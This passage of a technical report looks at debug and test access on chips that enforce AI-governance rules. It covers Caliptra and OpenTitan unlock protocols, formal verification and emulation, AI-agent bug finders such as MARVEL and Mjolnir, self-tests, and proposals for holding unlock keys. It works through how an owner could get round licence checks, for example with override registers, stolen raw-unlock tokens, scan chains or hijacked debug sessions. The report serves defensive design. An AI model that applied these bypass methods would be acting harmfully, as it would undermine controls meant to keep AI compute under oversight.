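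2. **Erase the secrets.** The hardware erases its working copies of the device secret and of the field entropy, which is further secret data that the chip can receive after leaving the factory. It does this before any debug interface opens, so nobody can use debug access to read them.
3. **Name a level.** The engineer's computer asks for level 3. The design allows up to eight levels by default, so the maker can let one team debug the memory controller without letting it debug everything else.
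4. **Send a challenge.** The chip answers with its 32-byte identifier and a 48-byte random number. The identifier ties the permission to this chip, so it won't work on another. The random number prevents replay, because a permission recorded during an earlier unlock contains a different number.
5. **Sign the challenge.** Whoever holds the private keys for level 3 signs the challenge. The reply repeats the identifier, the level and the random number, and adds two public keys and two signatures. One signature uses ECC P-384, an established elliptic-curve method, and the other uses ML-DSA-87, a newer method designed to withstand quantum computers.
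6. **Check the keys and signatures.** The chip hashes the two public keys and compares the result with the hash stored for level 3. This stops people from signing with keys of their own. If the hashes match, the chip verifies both signatures.
7. **Open one level.** The chip switches on the signal for level 3, and the memory controller's debug circuits respond to it. Each level has its own stored hash, so the keys for level 3 won't open level 5 unless the maker has used the same keys for both.

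The two signatures protect the chip against different risks. A large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve signatures, perhaps while chips sold today are still running, but ML-DSA is newer and has had less scrutiny. An attacker has to forge both. The reply is longer as a result, at about 7,500 bytes, nearly all of it for ML-DSA. Storing hashes instead of the keys saves fuses, because the eight hashes take up 384 bytes, whereas eight pairs of public keys would need about 21,500.

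The private keys can stay on the maker's signing server, because only the challenge and the reply travel between the server and the laboratory. But the challenge isn't signed, and the chip has just erased the secret it would need for signing, so the server has to rely on other evidence that a request comes from the right laboratory. Replay protection also depends on the chip's random-number generator. If an owner could make the generator repeat a number, an old reply would work again.

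The chip normally runs these checks from permanent code when it starts. Updatable firmware can run them later instead, but only if the pin was high when the chip came out of reset.

### What erasing the secrets does and doesn't protect

The Caliptra specification describes the erasure as irreversible in one place and temporary in another. "Temporary" seems more accurate, because the hardware clears only the copies in its registers and the originals stay in the fuses. After a restart with the pin low, the chip should be able to return to service with its old identity. Caliptra thus avoids the waste of OpenTitan's approach, which uses up a chip in every investigation.

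The chip erases its secrets before it checks anyone's permission. An owner who sets the pin high without the signing keys therefore gets a chip that can't prove its identity until the next normal restart. Even a legitimate engineer can't produce attestations in the chip's name during a debug session, so erasing the secrets first is a strong defence for a location check.

Erasing secrets doesn't protect a licence check. An owner with a valid unlock for the right part of the chip could set the bit that permits computation and run the computing units for as long as debug stayed open. The steps in the specification include no time limit, though OpenTitan's designers had considered one necessary. To prevent this, the maker could use the erasure signal to cut the computing units off from their main memory.

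Caliptra also erases only its own secrets. It sends a signal to the rest of the chip that debug is about to open, and the company that designs the rest has to make it erase any secrets stored there. If a governance feature kept its location key outside Caliptra and the designers forgot to connect this signal, the key would still be there when debug opened.

To prevent debug access altogether in Caliptra, a maker would have to leave out the unlock keys as well as choose the final production state. In OpenTitan, it could do this by choosing the final production state alone. Caliptra's version of that state only stops the chip from moving to the returned state. The hardware specification still allows the debug unlock in the final production state, although the access table in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* suggests otherwise.

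### The simpler check during manufacturing

Caliptra's debug unlock is simpler in the manufacturing state. The pin and the erasure work as they do in production, but the unlock has only one level and uses no challenge or signature. The engineer sends a secret token, and the chip hashes it and compares the result with a hash in its fuses. The comparison always takes the same time, so an attacker can't tell from a fast refusal that the first few bytes were wrong.

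Anyone who records the token on its way to the chip can reuse it on that chip and on any other chip with the same token. CHIPS Alliance accepted this because the chip enters the manufacturing state early, in an authorized company's facility, and the designers wanted to keep this phase simple.

The reasoning is weaker for a governance chip, because a packaging firm may be in a country whose government wants the chips. The erasure still prevents the factory from using this unlock to read the device secret, but in the same state the factory also writes the hashes of the eight production unlock keys. If it replaced one of them with the hash of its own keys, it could open that level on chips already sold. The hashes aren't secret, so before signing a chip's certificate, the maker could have the chip report them.

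Caliptra's factory also writes the token for the returned state while scan is still open, whereas OpenTitan treats that token as a root secret and writes it only after test access has closed. Caliptra partly compensates by requiring a separate pin as well as the token. A factory employee who kept a copy of the token would still need physical access to the chip, which the chip's owner has.

### What is left to the company that integrates Caliptra

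CHIPS Alliance wants integrators, the companies that build Caliptra into their own chips, to use its code unmodified. Its *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* (2025) adds that they shouldn't need to change the block's internals. But integrators design everything around the block, including much of what determines who can debug the chip.

#### Override registers

Caliptra defines only the lowest of the eight unlock levels, which opens the processors inside the subsystem. The integrator decides what the other seven open, using a set of override registers. An OR gate combines each register with one of the normal access signals and turns on if either input is on, so the register can open scan or the chip's main debug port even when the normal signal would keep it closed.

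The registers take effect only while the chip is in debug mode, so an owner can't use them without a successful unlock. But an unlock could open more than the maker intended. In the example, level 3 was meant for the memory controller. If the integrator connected level 3 to a register that opens scan for the whole chip outside Caliptra, the repair team could also set the bit that permits computation. Caliptra's own scan chains stay closed during a production unlock, but the circuit that permits or refuses computation will probably be outside Caliptra, next to the computing units.

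#### Routing the debug port

A large chip has many blocks with debug functions but only one set of JTAG pins, so a switch behind the pins determines which block an outside tool reaches. The life-cycle controller has its own port, which stays accessible in every state so that a tester can enter tokens and read the chip's state, even if the chip has been scrapped. The ports of Caliptra's two processors should be reachable only in debug mode, with limited exceptions for starting an unlock.

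CHIPS Alliance provides only a conceptual drawing of this switch and leaves its design to the integrator. Caliptra can close its own ports, but it can't control a port that the integrator connects to the pins by another route. An AI accelerator may contain dozens of small processors from different suppliers, each with a debug port. If one of these processors can write to the computing units' settings and Caliptra's signals don't control its port, the owner can change those settings without an unlock.

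#### The raw-unlock token

A chip's fuses are still blank when it needs its first token, so Caliptra and OpenTitan build the hash of this raw-unlock token into the circuit. This makes the token the same for every chip of the design. Every factory that runs the first tests needs the token, and a single leak exposes it for all of those chips. CHIPS Alliance requires each integrator to choose its own value with a secure random-number generator, so that a leak at one company doesn't affect the others.

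The token works only in the raw state, and a production chip can't return to that state, so an owner can't use the token to open a finished chip. But a thief who took unfinished chips from the factory could use it to move them to the test state and then write their own tokens, unlock keys and firmware keys. These chips would have no certificate from the maker, so an inspector wouldn't accept their attestations. If the governance feature is a licence check and the key that verifies licences is in the fuses, the thief could write their own key there too and sign licences for the chips. Building the licence key into the circuit would prevent this, but the maker could then never replace the key.

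Locking chips before shipping them reduces this risk. The locked test states work like the raw state, but they use tokens from the fuses, and the maker can give each chip different tokens.

Caliptra adds a temporary version of the raw unlock, which lets engineers test and calibrate the fuses before writing to them permanently. The chip returns to the raw state at the next reset. This temporary unlock requires only the hash of the token, not the token itself. The hash is part of the circuit, so someone who reconstructed the circuit from photographs could find it without a leak from the factory.

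### Opening one instrument at a time

Eight levels are few for a chip with hundreds of built-in instruments, such as temperature sensors, memory testers and buffers that record what a processor did. *Fine-Grained Access Management in Reconfigurable Scan Networks* (Baranowski, Kochte and Wunderlich, 2015) proposes a way to unlock each instrument separately.

Baranowski and colleagues built their method on a newer kind of scan chain, standardized as IEEE 1687, whose length can change. Each instrument is behind a gate controlled by one bit. The chain includes the instrument if the bit is 1 and bypasses it if the bit is 0. Normally anyone who can shift data through the chain can set these bits. The method gives the gates of sensitive instruments a second bit and adds a controller that restricts who can change it.

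Each protected instrument has its own secret, which the chip stores. Suppose a chip protects two instruments, a recording buffer in the memory controller with the secret *k*<sub>a</sub> and the debug circuit of the licence check with the secret *k*<sub>b</sub>. A repair firm knows only *k*<sub>a</sub>. It asks to open the first gate and not the second, and the chip sends back a random challenge. The firm then has to return

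response = hash(challenge | *k*<sub>a</sub>)

where the vertical bar means that one value follows the other. To open both gates, it would need hash(challenge | *k*<sub>a</sub> | *k*<sub>b</sub>), which it can't calculate. The firm might instead send the correct response for the first gate and then try to set the bits for both. The controller compares the new settings with the original request and blocks any that differ.

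With 256 protected instruments, unlocking any combination of them takes 788 clock ticks, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond at ten million ticks a second. Most of the extra circuitry is needed only once, so if the chip already has a circuit for calculating hashes, protecting 256 instruments takes less than five times the area needed to protect one. Even with a new hash circuit, the total area was about 0.04 square millimetres in the 45-nanometre technology that Baranowski and colleagues used, which would be negligible on an AI accelerator.

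For their measurements, Baranowski and colleagues built the secrets into the chip's logic, which would be a problem on a governance chip. Every copy has the same secrets, so an owner would need to open only one chip to learn them. They noted that other protocols could replace theirs, so a designer could keep the gates and control them with signatures like Caliptra's. The chip would then hold only hashes of public keys, which can't be used to forge a permission.

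The scheme also doesn't protect the connection after an unlock. Baranowski and colleagues warned that an adversary could take over the chip once an authorized person had unlocked it. They recommended working in a place that adversaries can't enter, or adding a code to every message so the chip can reject forged ones.

Caliptra appears to have the same weakness, because its signatures open the port to whoever is connected. If the maker's engineers unlocked a governance chip remotely in the owner's data centre, the owner could disconnect their tool and attach another. Unless every debug command carried such a code, the maker would have to receive the chip in its own laboratory before unlocking it.

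### When the customer is the authorized person

Silicon Labs, which makes wireless chips for connected devices, also sells chips with a debug unlock. Its *Introduction to Secure Debug* lists three kinds of lock and two kinds of unlock for Series 2 chips, and the company offers to set the chosen lock before the chips leave the factory. Silicon Labs (2024) describes a debug lock for the SiWx917 Wi-Fi chip that uses a token and a challenge, as Caliptra's production unlock does.

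Silicon Labs' chips differ from governance chips mainly in who needs to unlock debug access. Silicon Labs expects its users to unlock it to write code, diagnose failures, service products and reprogram existing stock. That makes sense for a company that builds the chip into a door lock and wants to keep burglars out. On a governance chip, a customer with permission to reprogram existing stock could replace the firmware that checks licences.

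A version of OpenTitan for use in larger chips divides debug authority between the chip's owner and its maker. Unlike the stand-alone design, it allows a temporary unlock. OpenTitan's *SoC Debug Control (soc_dbg_ctrl)* lets the owner authorize ordinary debug tools, which can halt the processors and control their software. Scan and similar functions need the maker's authorization, and an owner can require the maker's engineers to get the owner's permission first. The chip accepts these authorizations only during a short window at startup.

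As in the stand-alone design, opening debug changes the chip's keys, but an unlock by the owner or the maker changes only that party's root key. If a governance chip derived its attestation key from the maker's root key alone, an owner could open ordinary debug access, alter the running firmware and still sign attestations with the usual key. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the owner's unlock also change the attestation key, or block the owner's debug tools from accessing any processor that runs the governance feature.

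## How can a governance feature be tested without exposing its secrets?

Debug locks are made of circuits and firmware, which can contain errors like any other part of a chip. The maker has to find those errors, and any in the governance feature itself, without giving engineers, factories or later owners a way to read the keys.

Testing a governance feature is easiest before manufacture, when the design contains no real keys and engineers can inspect all of it. They can test the first chips with dummy keys. Once a chip has its real keys, its tests should reveal as little as possible, which makes faults harder to diagnose.

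### Two conditions that should always hold

Designers write a chip's circuits as source code. In formal verification, a program tries to prove that the design meets a stated condition in every state the design can reach. If the condition fails, the program can produce a counterexample, a specific sequence of events that violates it.

The designers of a governance chip should prove two conditions about debug access. The arrow means that whenever the left side is true, the right side must be too.

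- No debug signal is active in production without a valid unlock:
 (production state AND debug signal on) → valid unlock for that signal
- No debug mode permits computation that the governance feature would refuse:
 (debug or test mode on AND feature refuses) → no computation

Suppose a design error makes the chip treat the production state as a test state:

| Life-cycle state | Valid unlock | Debug signal, correct design | Debug signal, faulty design |
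|---|---|---|---|
| Test | no | on | on |
| Production | no | off | on |
| Production | yes | on | on |

The program would report the middle row as a counterexample. A real controller has far too many combinations to list, but the program can rule out large groups of them at once.

The proof's value depends on how it defines a valid unlock. If "valid" means only that an "unlocked" bit is 1, the condition holds even when faulty firmware sets that bit without checking a signature. "Valid" should mean that the chip has verified a signature for this chip, this level and this challenge since its last restart. In Caliptra, a program on the chip does much of this verification, so designers would have to check the code as well as the circuits.

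The condition on computation is harder to meet. Someone in debug mode may be able to set the cell that stores the result of the licence check, and a cell set through scan may keep its value when scan closes. The proof therefore can't treat that cell as the feature's decision. Refusal has to depend on the licence's signature, chip name and expiry date.

Cutting the computing units off from main memory, as suggested earlier, would prevent useful work during debug or scan, provided that the debug and scan signals controlled the cut-off directly and the chip restarted whenever debug closed. The cut-off would also make faults in the memory controller harder to diagnose.

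The condition needs an exception for bring-up, because the first chips run with the governance feature off. The exception should cover only the test state, which a production chip can't re-enter. If it also covered the returned state, an owner who obtained the token for that state could run the chip without a licence.

### Tracing a key to a test output

Designers should also prove that no path leads from a key register to a test output. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (Rahman, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes information-flow tracking, in which a tool labels the key as secret and passes the label on to every value the chip calculates from it. If the label reaches a test output, the tool reports it.

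The same requirement can be written as a condition on two copies of the chip that differ only in their keys:

(same inputs AND different keys) → same test output

The chip in the four-bit scan attack described earlier fails this condition. With input 3, the chain outputs 1111 when the key is 9. When the key is 8, the chip looks up 3 XOR 8, which is B, and the chain outputs 1000. The design would still have passed a simpler check for only whether the key register is in the scan chain.

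Some outputs, such as the signature on a location reply, have to depend on a key. Engineers must list these as exceptions, and a careless exception can hide a real leak. Rahman and colleagues note that a cautious tool raises many false alarms, while a less cautious one can miss real violations. Design software usually adds the scan chains after engineers have written the source code, so the engineers have to repeat the check on the finished circuit.

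Formal tools work best on a small block such as a root of trust, because the number of possible states grows too quickly for them to handle a whole chip well. On a governance chip, checking only the root of trust could miss a key that leaves it by a permitted route and reaches a debug port in a neighbouring block.

The proofs also cover only what the model includes. Cullen's attack on the RP2350 worked because a memory without power kept returning its last value, and a model of the digital logic would not normally include that behaviour. An ordinary proof also assumes that no laser flips a cell. Designers could have the tool check whether the conditions still hold if any one cell flips at any time, though this makes the proof much larger.

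### What emulation adds

Emulation means running a chip design on reconfigurable chips or special machines before manufacturing it. Engineers can request a debug unlock from the real firmware, put the emulated chip to sleep and wake it again. Rahman and colleagues put typical speeds for large designs in the megahertz range, or millions of clock ticks a second.

Suppose a licence check fails only when a 40-bit counter overflows, after about 1.1 trillion ticks. A finished chip running at a billion ticks a second reaches that point in 18 minutes. An emulator running at a million ticks a second needs almost 13 days, and a detailed simulation at one tick a second would need about 35,000 years. A formal tool might find the error without waiting for the counter, but only if someone had stated the right condition for it to check.

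Emulation is good at finding errors that depend on long sequences of operations or on firmware and circuits working together. It misses errors in sequences that nobody tries and effects that appear only in real silicon. Engineers can use dummy keys throughout, so they can inspect any signal the emulator makes visible.

### Practising on chips with planted flaws

Researchers rarely get to see commercial chip designs, so they often test their methods on designs from hardware-hacking competitions. The organisers take an open-source chip, plant flaws modelled on real ones, and ask teams to find and explain them. The 54-team contest in 2018, mentioned earlier, was the first in a series called HackTheSilicon. Rostami, Singh and colleagues, who help to organise the series, report in *AttackonCTF* (2026) that it has had 15 competitions and more than 1,600 participants since then.

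Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, describe using six methods on altered versions of OpenTitan in 2024 and 2025. Each exposed flaws that would matter on a governance chip:

| Method | How it works | Example of a flaw it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | runs prepared tests and examines failures | test and debug functions were on in the production state |
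| Formal property check | tries to prove a stated condition | software could read a secret key |
| Information-flow check | follows secret data through the design | parts of an encryption key reached readable registers |
| Lint | looks for suspicious patterns in the source code | the power controller skipped a check of the boot program |
| Language model | compares code with known kinds of weakness | a defence against power measurements was disabled |
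| Fuzzing | varies inputs to reach untested parts of the design | alarms for a faulty randomness source were stuck |

The last flaw could undermine a debug unlock's protection against replayed permissions.

Paria and colleagues chose these as representative examples and didn't measure how many flaws each method missed, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. It does show that an ordinary test of the production state can reveal a violation of the first of the two conditions without a formal proof, if somebody runs the test and investigates when it fails.

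### MARVEL and the life-cycle controller

In *MARVEL*, Collini, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the search with AI agents, programs in which a language model plans its own steps and uses tools. A supervising agent reads the chip's documentation, works out what the design should protect, and gives tasks to six specialised agents. These write conditions for a formal tool to check, run simulations and lint checks, and look for known weaknesses, repeated mistakes and lines that seem out of place.

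The team ran it with the language model GPT-5 on 12 blocks of a competition chip from 2025, again based on OpenTitan. The blocks contained 39 planted flaws:

| Block | Planted flaws | Found | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle controller | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fuse controller | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| AES encryption | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Coprocessor for public-key cryptography | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Hash-based authentication | 3 | 3 | 0 |
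| Seven other blocks | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 39 | 19 | 18 |

MARVEL produced 51 reports in all. The researchers classed 14 of them as warnings because they described a relevant concern but no exploitable flaw. Checking a block took 18 to 53 minutes and cost about $3 on average.

MARVEL found that someone had added the production state to the life-cycle controller's group of states that open test and debug functions. A chip with this flaw would leave the factory looking locked, because its fuses would record the production state, but scan, memory back doors and processor debug would all stay open. It would also derive its keys as if it were still in a test state, losing OpenTitan's separation between test and production keys.

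Another flaw in the same block made the chip compare only 32 of the 128 bits in a hashed token. A limit on wrong guesses wouldn't help much, because anyone who knew the stored hash could use their own computer to find a token whose hash matched those 32 bits, which takes about four billion tries, and then enter it once.

The result for the fuse controller is more worrying, because that block protects stored secrets. MARVEL found one of the ten flaws in it. A hidden two-bit counter switched off the controller's read and write locks after three permitted accesses. If a test had tried a forbidden read straight after a restart, the chip would have correctly refused it.

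Competition results may also overstate what these tools can do on a new design. Rostami and colleagues tested other language-model detectors on 50 flaws from three 2025 competitions, including the one that MARVEL used. The detectors found between 75 and 83 per cent of the flaws, but they either received the differences between the altered chip and the public original or could search material that included the original.

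The researchers then rewrote parts of the code that two of the detectors examined, without changing what it did. With the most extensive rewriting, those detectors still found about half the flaws but raised many more false alarms. The share of their reports that were correct fell from 67 and 69 per cent to about 15 per cent. Rostami and colleagues concluded that the detectors had been comparing versions instead of reasoning about security.

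That conclusion may be too strong, since finding half the flaws in rewritten code still takes some understanding. The study also didn't test MARVEL. But the model behind MARVEL may have been trained on the public OpenTitan code, and a new governance feature would have no public original to compare with.

### Mjolnir and unplanted bugs

In *MJOLNIR* (November 2026), MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues looked for bugs that nobody had planted. They studied firmware and circuits from Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware project for servers' roots of trust. The six parts they scanned contained about 72,000 lines of code.

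Mjolnir gives its agents a short description of what each project has to protect and whom it trusts. It then works in stages:

1. One agent examines each source file and reports possible bugs.
2. Another merges reports of the same bug.
3. A sceptical reviewer rejects reports that the code doesn't support.
4. A further agent tries to reproduce each remaining bug, using the project's own test tools and leaving the production code unchanged.
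5. The reviewer examines the result.

The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown bugs that affect security. The number of distinct bugs is probably smaller, because 37 of the findings came from nine scans of the same Caliptra firmware with three models, and the study counted a bug again if another scan reported it. The other 27, including five in OpenTitan's circuits, came from single scans of the remaining parts.

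Experts also disagreed about what counts as a bug. When more than one Caliptra maintainer judged a finding, they agreed only about half the time, mainly because one maintainer gave less weight to missing protections that weren't exploitable by themselves. The researchers settled the disputed cases by rechecking the source code.

To estimate how much Mjolnir misses, they collected 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware. The maintainers had fixed all of them after the training data of the two models in this test ended, so the models shouldn't have learned the answers. The comparison is with the best of four simpler arrangements that used one agent and the same model:

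| Model | Mjolnir | Best single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 of 34 (29%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17 of 34 (50%) | 12 of 34 (35%) |

Each arrangement ran only once per model, so small differences may be due to chance. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the first agents found 18 of the bugs, but the reviewer wrongly dismissed eight of them. A reviewer strict enough to filter out false alarms can also discard real bugs.

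Several of the known bugs affected the debug unlock described in the previous section. In one, the chip didn't check that a permission belonged to it. Mjolnir found this bug with both models. Another made the chip accept an unlock when the stored hash of the public keys was blank or erased. A maker that tried to disable debug permanently by leaving out the unlock keys might therefore have left it open. In a third, the chip hashed the public keys in memory that other parts of the system could still change, so an attacker might have swapped the keys after the check.

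Mjolnir can't confirm bugs that need real hardware. It runs firmware on a software model and simulates circuits one module at a time, so it can't show how a whole chip behaves or what happens when someone lowers the voltage. It can report that a protection against fault injection is missing, but it can't demonstrate the consequences. Two maintainers also rejected one of its reports because the real circuits blocked an access that the software model had allowed.

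Independent reviewers can use such tools on a governance chip if the maker shows them its design. Reviewers can also notice that a required check is missing, which a formal tool won't catch unless someone has stated the requirement. They don't need any keys, so the keys stay secret, and the review doesn't require giving up any diagnostic detail. But they can't tell whether the factory built the design they reviewed. If the maker publishes the design, owners can run the same tools, so the maker should run them first. It should also run them repeatedly, because one scan can miss a lot. In five Mjolnir scans of the same firmware, 16 of 25 separate issues appeared in only one scan.

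### Dummy keys on first silicon

Engineers need open scan and debug access on the first chips, so those chips shouldn't contain real secrets. Engineers can instead load dummy keys whose values they know. OpenTitan's developers already do this in simulation. Collini and colleagues reproduce OpenTitan test names that refer to a boot program "with fake keys".

To test a licence check, an engineer would load a dummy verification key and sign a licence with its private counterpart. The chip should accept that licence and reject versions that have expired, name another chip or contain one altered bit. If the result is wrong, the engineer can stop the chip and see which comparison went wrong. The engineer can also test the same chip through changes of temperature, voltage and power state that no simulation reproduces exactly.

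This finds most errors in the logic, but not faults in the cells that will store the real key or in the wires that deliver it. Because the chip never leaves the test state, this also misses errors that appear only in the locked production state, like the one in the competition chip.

The factory should therefore create the real secrets only after test access closes, as OpenTitan requires, and then check the chip from outside:

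- Send a random challenge and verify the signed reply with the chip's public key.
- Restart the chip at different temperatures and make sure the public key stays the same, because an unreliable fuse could change the device secret.
- Compare public keys across chips. Two identical keys would suggest a faulty source of randomness.
- Send an expired licence and one signed with the dummy key. The chip should reject both.
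- Try scan and debug commands without an unlock.

These checks show that a chip is faulty but often not why. If its public key changes after a restart, nobody can read the fuses to find the unreliable one, and the maker may have to scrap the chip. The maker could put a few sample chips through the whole production process with dummy secrets, so that engineers know what every answer should be. Those samples must never receive certificates.

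Even when each step works, doing the steps in the wrong order can expose a secret. One known Caliptra bug let the boot program write a device secret while the pin that requests debug access was on. Designers should make the chip refuse to create real secrets whenever test or debug access is open or requested.

Checking that production chips reject a licence signed with the dummy key guards against a mistake like Nvidia's release of its development driver. If the chips still trusted that key, any engineer or contractor who had kept it could sign licences for all of them.

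### Self-tests that return a short signature

Chips in production and in data centres still need tests for broken and worn-out circuits. In a built-in self-test, the chip generates test patterns, runs them through its circuits, and compresses the responses into a short number called a signature, which is unrelated to a cryptographic signature.

The compression works like taking a remainder. Suppose the correct responses together form the number 52,817, and the chip keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97, which is 49. A faulty chip that produces 52,917 has a remainder of 52, so it fails the test. A fault that changes the responses to 52,914 would go undetected, because the remainder is again 49. The test would miss about one wrong response in 97. Real chips use a binary version of the same arithmetic, and with a 32-bit signature only about one random error in four billion goes undetected.

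Self-tests are good at finding broken gates, and they can also find slow ones when run at full clock speed. Random patterns are much worse at testing circuits that react only to rare values. Suppose a licence check compares a 32-bit chip number with the one in the licence. A million random patterns have about a one in 4,300 chance of producing a match, so a comparison circuit that could never report a match would probably pass.

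The chip could test its licence check with built-in examples, including a valid licence, an expired one and one with a false signature. During the test, the result must not reach the circuit that enables the computing units. Otherwise an owner might interrupt the test just after the valid example and leave the chip unlocked.

A short signature can still reveal a secret. If the four-bit cipher used its real key and stopped after one pattern, the signature would depend directly on the key. Even after thousands of patterns, if only one byte of a key affected the signature, an attacker could simulate all 256 values of that byte and see which gives the right signature. The chip should therefore disconnect the real keys during a self-test and always run the same full sequence of patterns.

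That rule makes diagnosis harder. An engineer who could stop a 1,024-pattern test anywhere could find the first failing pattern in about ten runs by repeatedly halving the range. But an attacker would use the same control to stop a calculation early. The maker can allow this control while the chip is in the test state and has dummy keys, then remove it in production.

### Comparing answers on the chip

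With on-chip comparison, a tester sends the chip a test pattern and the correct response. The chip compares its own response with the correct one and returns only pass or fail. Factories can still use the detailed patterns of an ordinary scan test, which find rare faults that random patterns miss. Intel's In-Field Scan also shows the operator little more than the result.

A single pass/fail answer for a 128-bit response reveals very little, because an attacker would have to guess all 128 bits at once. But testers often tell a chip to ignore some cells, since certain values are unpredictable even on a good chip. If an attacker could choose which cells to ignore, they could ignore all but one and learn its value from the pass/fail answer. Repeating this 128 times would reveal the whole response. A chip that gave a separate answer for each bit would also reveal the whole response, just as an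 open scan chain would.

To prevent this, the chip should accept only complete, maker-signed sets of test patterns, expected responses and cells to ignore, and should report a single pass or fail result at the end. The signed set must also disconnect the real keys, since a mistake in that step would send them through the circuits being tested. Engineers then learn that a chip failed but not which cell was wrong. To identify the cell, they would need a debug unlock or a chip with a similar fault that is still in the test state.

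If the comparison circuit's output is stuck at "pass", a chip will pass the test even if it has other faults. The maker can detect this by including one deliberately wrong response and checking that the chip reports a failure. An owner might also fake the report, so an inspector who relies on it should send a fresh random number and ask for an attestation that includes both that number and the test result.

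### What a short schedule removes first

Even a maker with a fixed launch date will check that the chip computes correctly, because customers won't buy one that doesn't. According to Paria and colleagues, standard tests of this kind rarely check whether a design also permits unintended behaviour. A governance feature can pass all of them and still accept expired licences.

Long attack campaigns are therefore likely to be cut first. Rahman and colleagues note that these can take several weeks in slow test environments, and a campaign that finds nothing leaves the maker with little to show for the time. It is also easy to skip repeating the proofs after late design changes, but the earlier proofs don't cover a debug connection added since. The maker may also skip a second round of manufacture, even though voltage and laser attacks can't be tried properly until the first chips are made.

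The Chip Security Act would allow makers a year, which is less time than CNAS estimates they need to harden the hardware. A maker that chose new circuits over software or inspections could therefore face this pressure from the start.

Errors that testing misses may be permanent. The first program a chip runs is in its boot ROM, a memory whose contents the factory builds into the silicon. This program checks the updatable firmware before letting it run, and it has to be unchangeable because an owner who could replace it could remove the check. But the maker can't replace it either, and can't redraw circuits on a finished chip. MacDonald and colleagues point out that such flaws remain in every device the maker has sold.

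At least eight of the 34 known Caliptra bugs were in boot-ROM code. The maintainers have fixed that code for future chips, but chips made with the older release keep the bugs. Later firmware can sometimes avoid a faulty function, but not if an attacker can exploit the bug before that firmware starts. The only complete repair is to replace the chips. A maker can do that in data centres it knows about, but it may not know where smuggled chips are.

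## Who should hold the unlock keys, and how could another country check the lock?

After a maker has tested and sold its governance chips, someone still holds the keys that reopen debug access. Who should hold them depends partly on how determined the chips' owner is to get around the rule.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) uses three categories of attackers from CNAS: those who spend little and are very afraid of discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught, and those who don't care who finds out. Inspections can deter the first two groups, but stopping the third requires a chip that won't work for them.

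In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) mainly considers a secret project with a budget of about a billion dollars. Petrie's goal is to stop anyone from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. For 10,000 chips, that budget comes to $100,000 per chip, which is probably more than each chip costs. Petrie's harder case is a state that attacks openly and may have helped to design or manufacture the chips.

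### Erasing secrets doesn't stop the computing units

Caliptra protects its keys by erasing its secrets, but many owners would rather have unrestricted computation than the keys. Even after the erasure, an owner with a valid debug unlock could set the bit that enables the computing units.

If an owner did this on 1,000 licensed chips, a foreign inspector would notice that the chips had stopped sending attestations, but they could still be used to train a model. The erasure would therefore achieve very little against an owner who doesn't mind being caught.

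Petrie and Aarne (2025) make a similar distinction in *Part II* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. They propose a small processor that checks what an AI chip is doing, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The enclosure can protect data by deleting it when it detects an attack, but to restrict future use of the AI chip, it has to disable the chip before the attacker gets past the restriction.

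Deleting information is easier than destroying a function, so designers could make the function depend on information that can be deleted. For example, the chip might need firmware that it can decrypt only with its device secret. Petrie and Aarne point out that if all the chips use the same firmware, an owner needs only one decrypted copy, which a single employee of the maker could leak. Settings unique to each chip would be harder to replace, though an owner might be able to work them out by recalibrating the chip.

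The alternative is to damage the chip when someone tampers with it. Petrie and Aarne suggest scattering thousands or millions of antifuses across the chip. An antifuse starts disconnected, and a high voltage connects it permanently. If the chip works only with a particular pattern of connections, a tamper alarm can ruin it by changing the pattern.

If a repair triggered the same response as an attack, it would destroy the chip it was meant to save. An authorized debug unlock could instead block useful computation until the next restart, and only a detected attack would cause permanent damage. Even then, false alarms would be expensive. If each chip had one every hundred years on average, a data centre with 10,000 chips would lose about 100 a year.

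### Debug access in the governance proposals

The main design of Petrie's off-switch, by contrast, stores no secrets on the chip. Each AI chip has thousands of small security blocks that each control something essential, such as the routing of data. A block generates a random number, checks that an authorizer has signed a licence for that number, and adds to a usage allowance. Computation uses up the allowance, and the block stops its part of the chip when none is left.

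The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. If every debug unlock began and ended with a power cycle, the chip would need new licences before it could compute again. An attacker would also have to defeat most of the blocks separately without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of an Nvidia H100.

But Petrie doesn't discuss debug or test access, and a scan chain could undo much of this protection. If the cells that hold the allowances are in the chain, anyone who can shift data through it can fill all 10,000 allowances in one pass. Similarly, the RP2350's eight copies of its debug setting failed because a single fault in a shared path affected them all.

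Leaving those cells out of the chain would make faults in them harder to find. Petrie acknowledges that a flawed block could stop legitimate use, and expects makers to manage this risk with the techniques they use for other ready-made blocks, which include scan and debug. Designers could compromise by keeping the cells in the chain but disabling the functions they control during scan, then clearing every allowance before the chip returns to normal operation.

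The other main proposals also say little about this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* notes that engineers use performance counters for debugging, and that a governance feature needs meters that users can't reset. It also warns that the methods chipmakers use to analyse failed chips can help attackers inspect and modify chips. But it doesn't mention JTAG, scan chains or debug unlocks.

Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for their system, including resistance to physical attack and the absence of back doors. They ask that the system not interfere with AI developers' debugging, but none of the requirements deals with the maker's test and debug access.

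CNAS's published summary of its 2024 report recommends hardening the chips and paying people to find flaws, but doesn't mention debug access. CNAS's later working paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), doesn't mention it either.

The think tank RAND also published a study of such features in 2024. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the RAND researchers divided a licensing scheme into the licence, a usage meter, and an action that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. Someone with debug access might reset the meter or block the action without forging a licence. The paper warns about tampering with both, but only in general terms.

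These papers may be treating debug locks as part of ordinary hardware security. That would be reasonable in an early proposal, but it leaves open who should be able to unlock a chip.

### Four ways to hold the keys

In the table, the host state is the country where the chips run.

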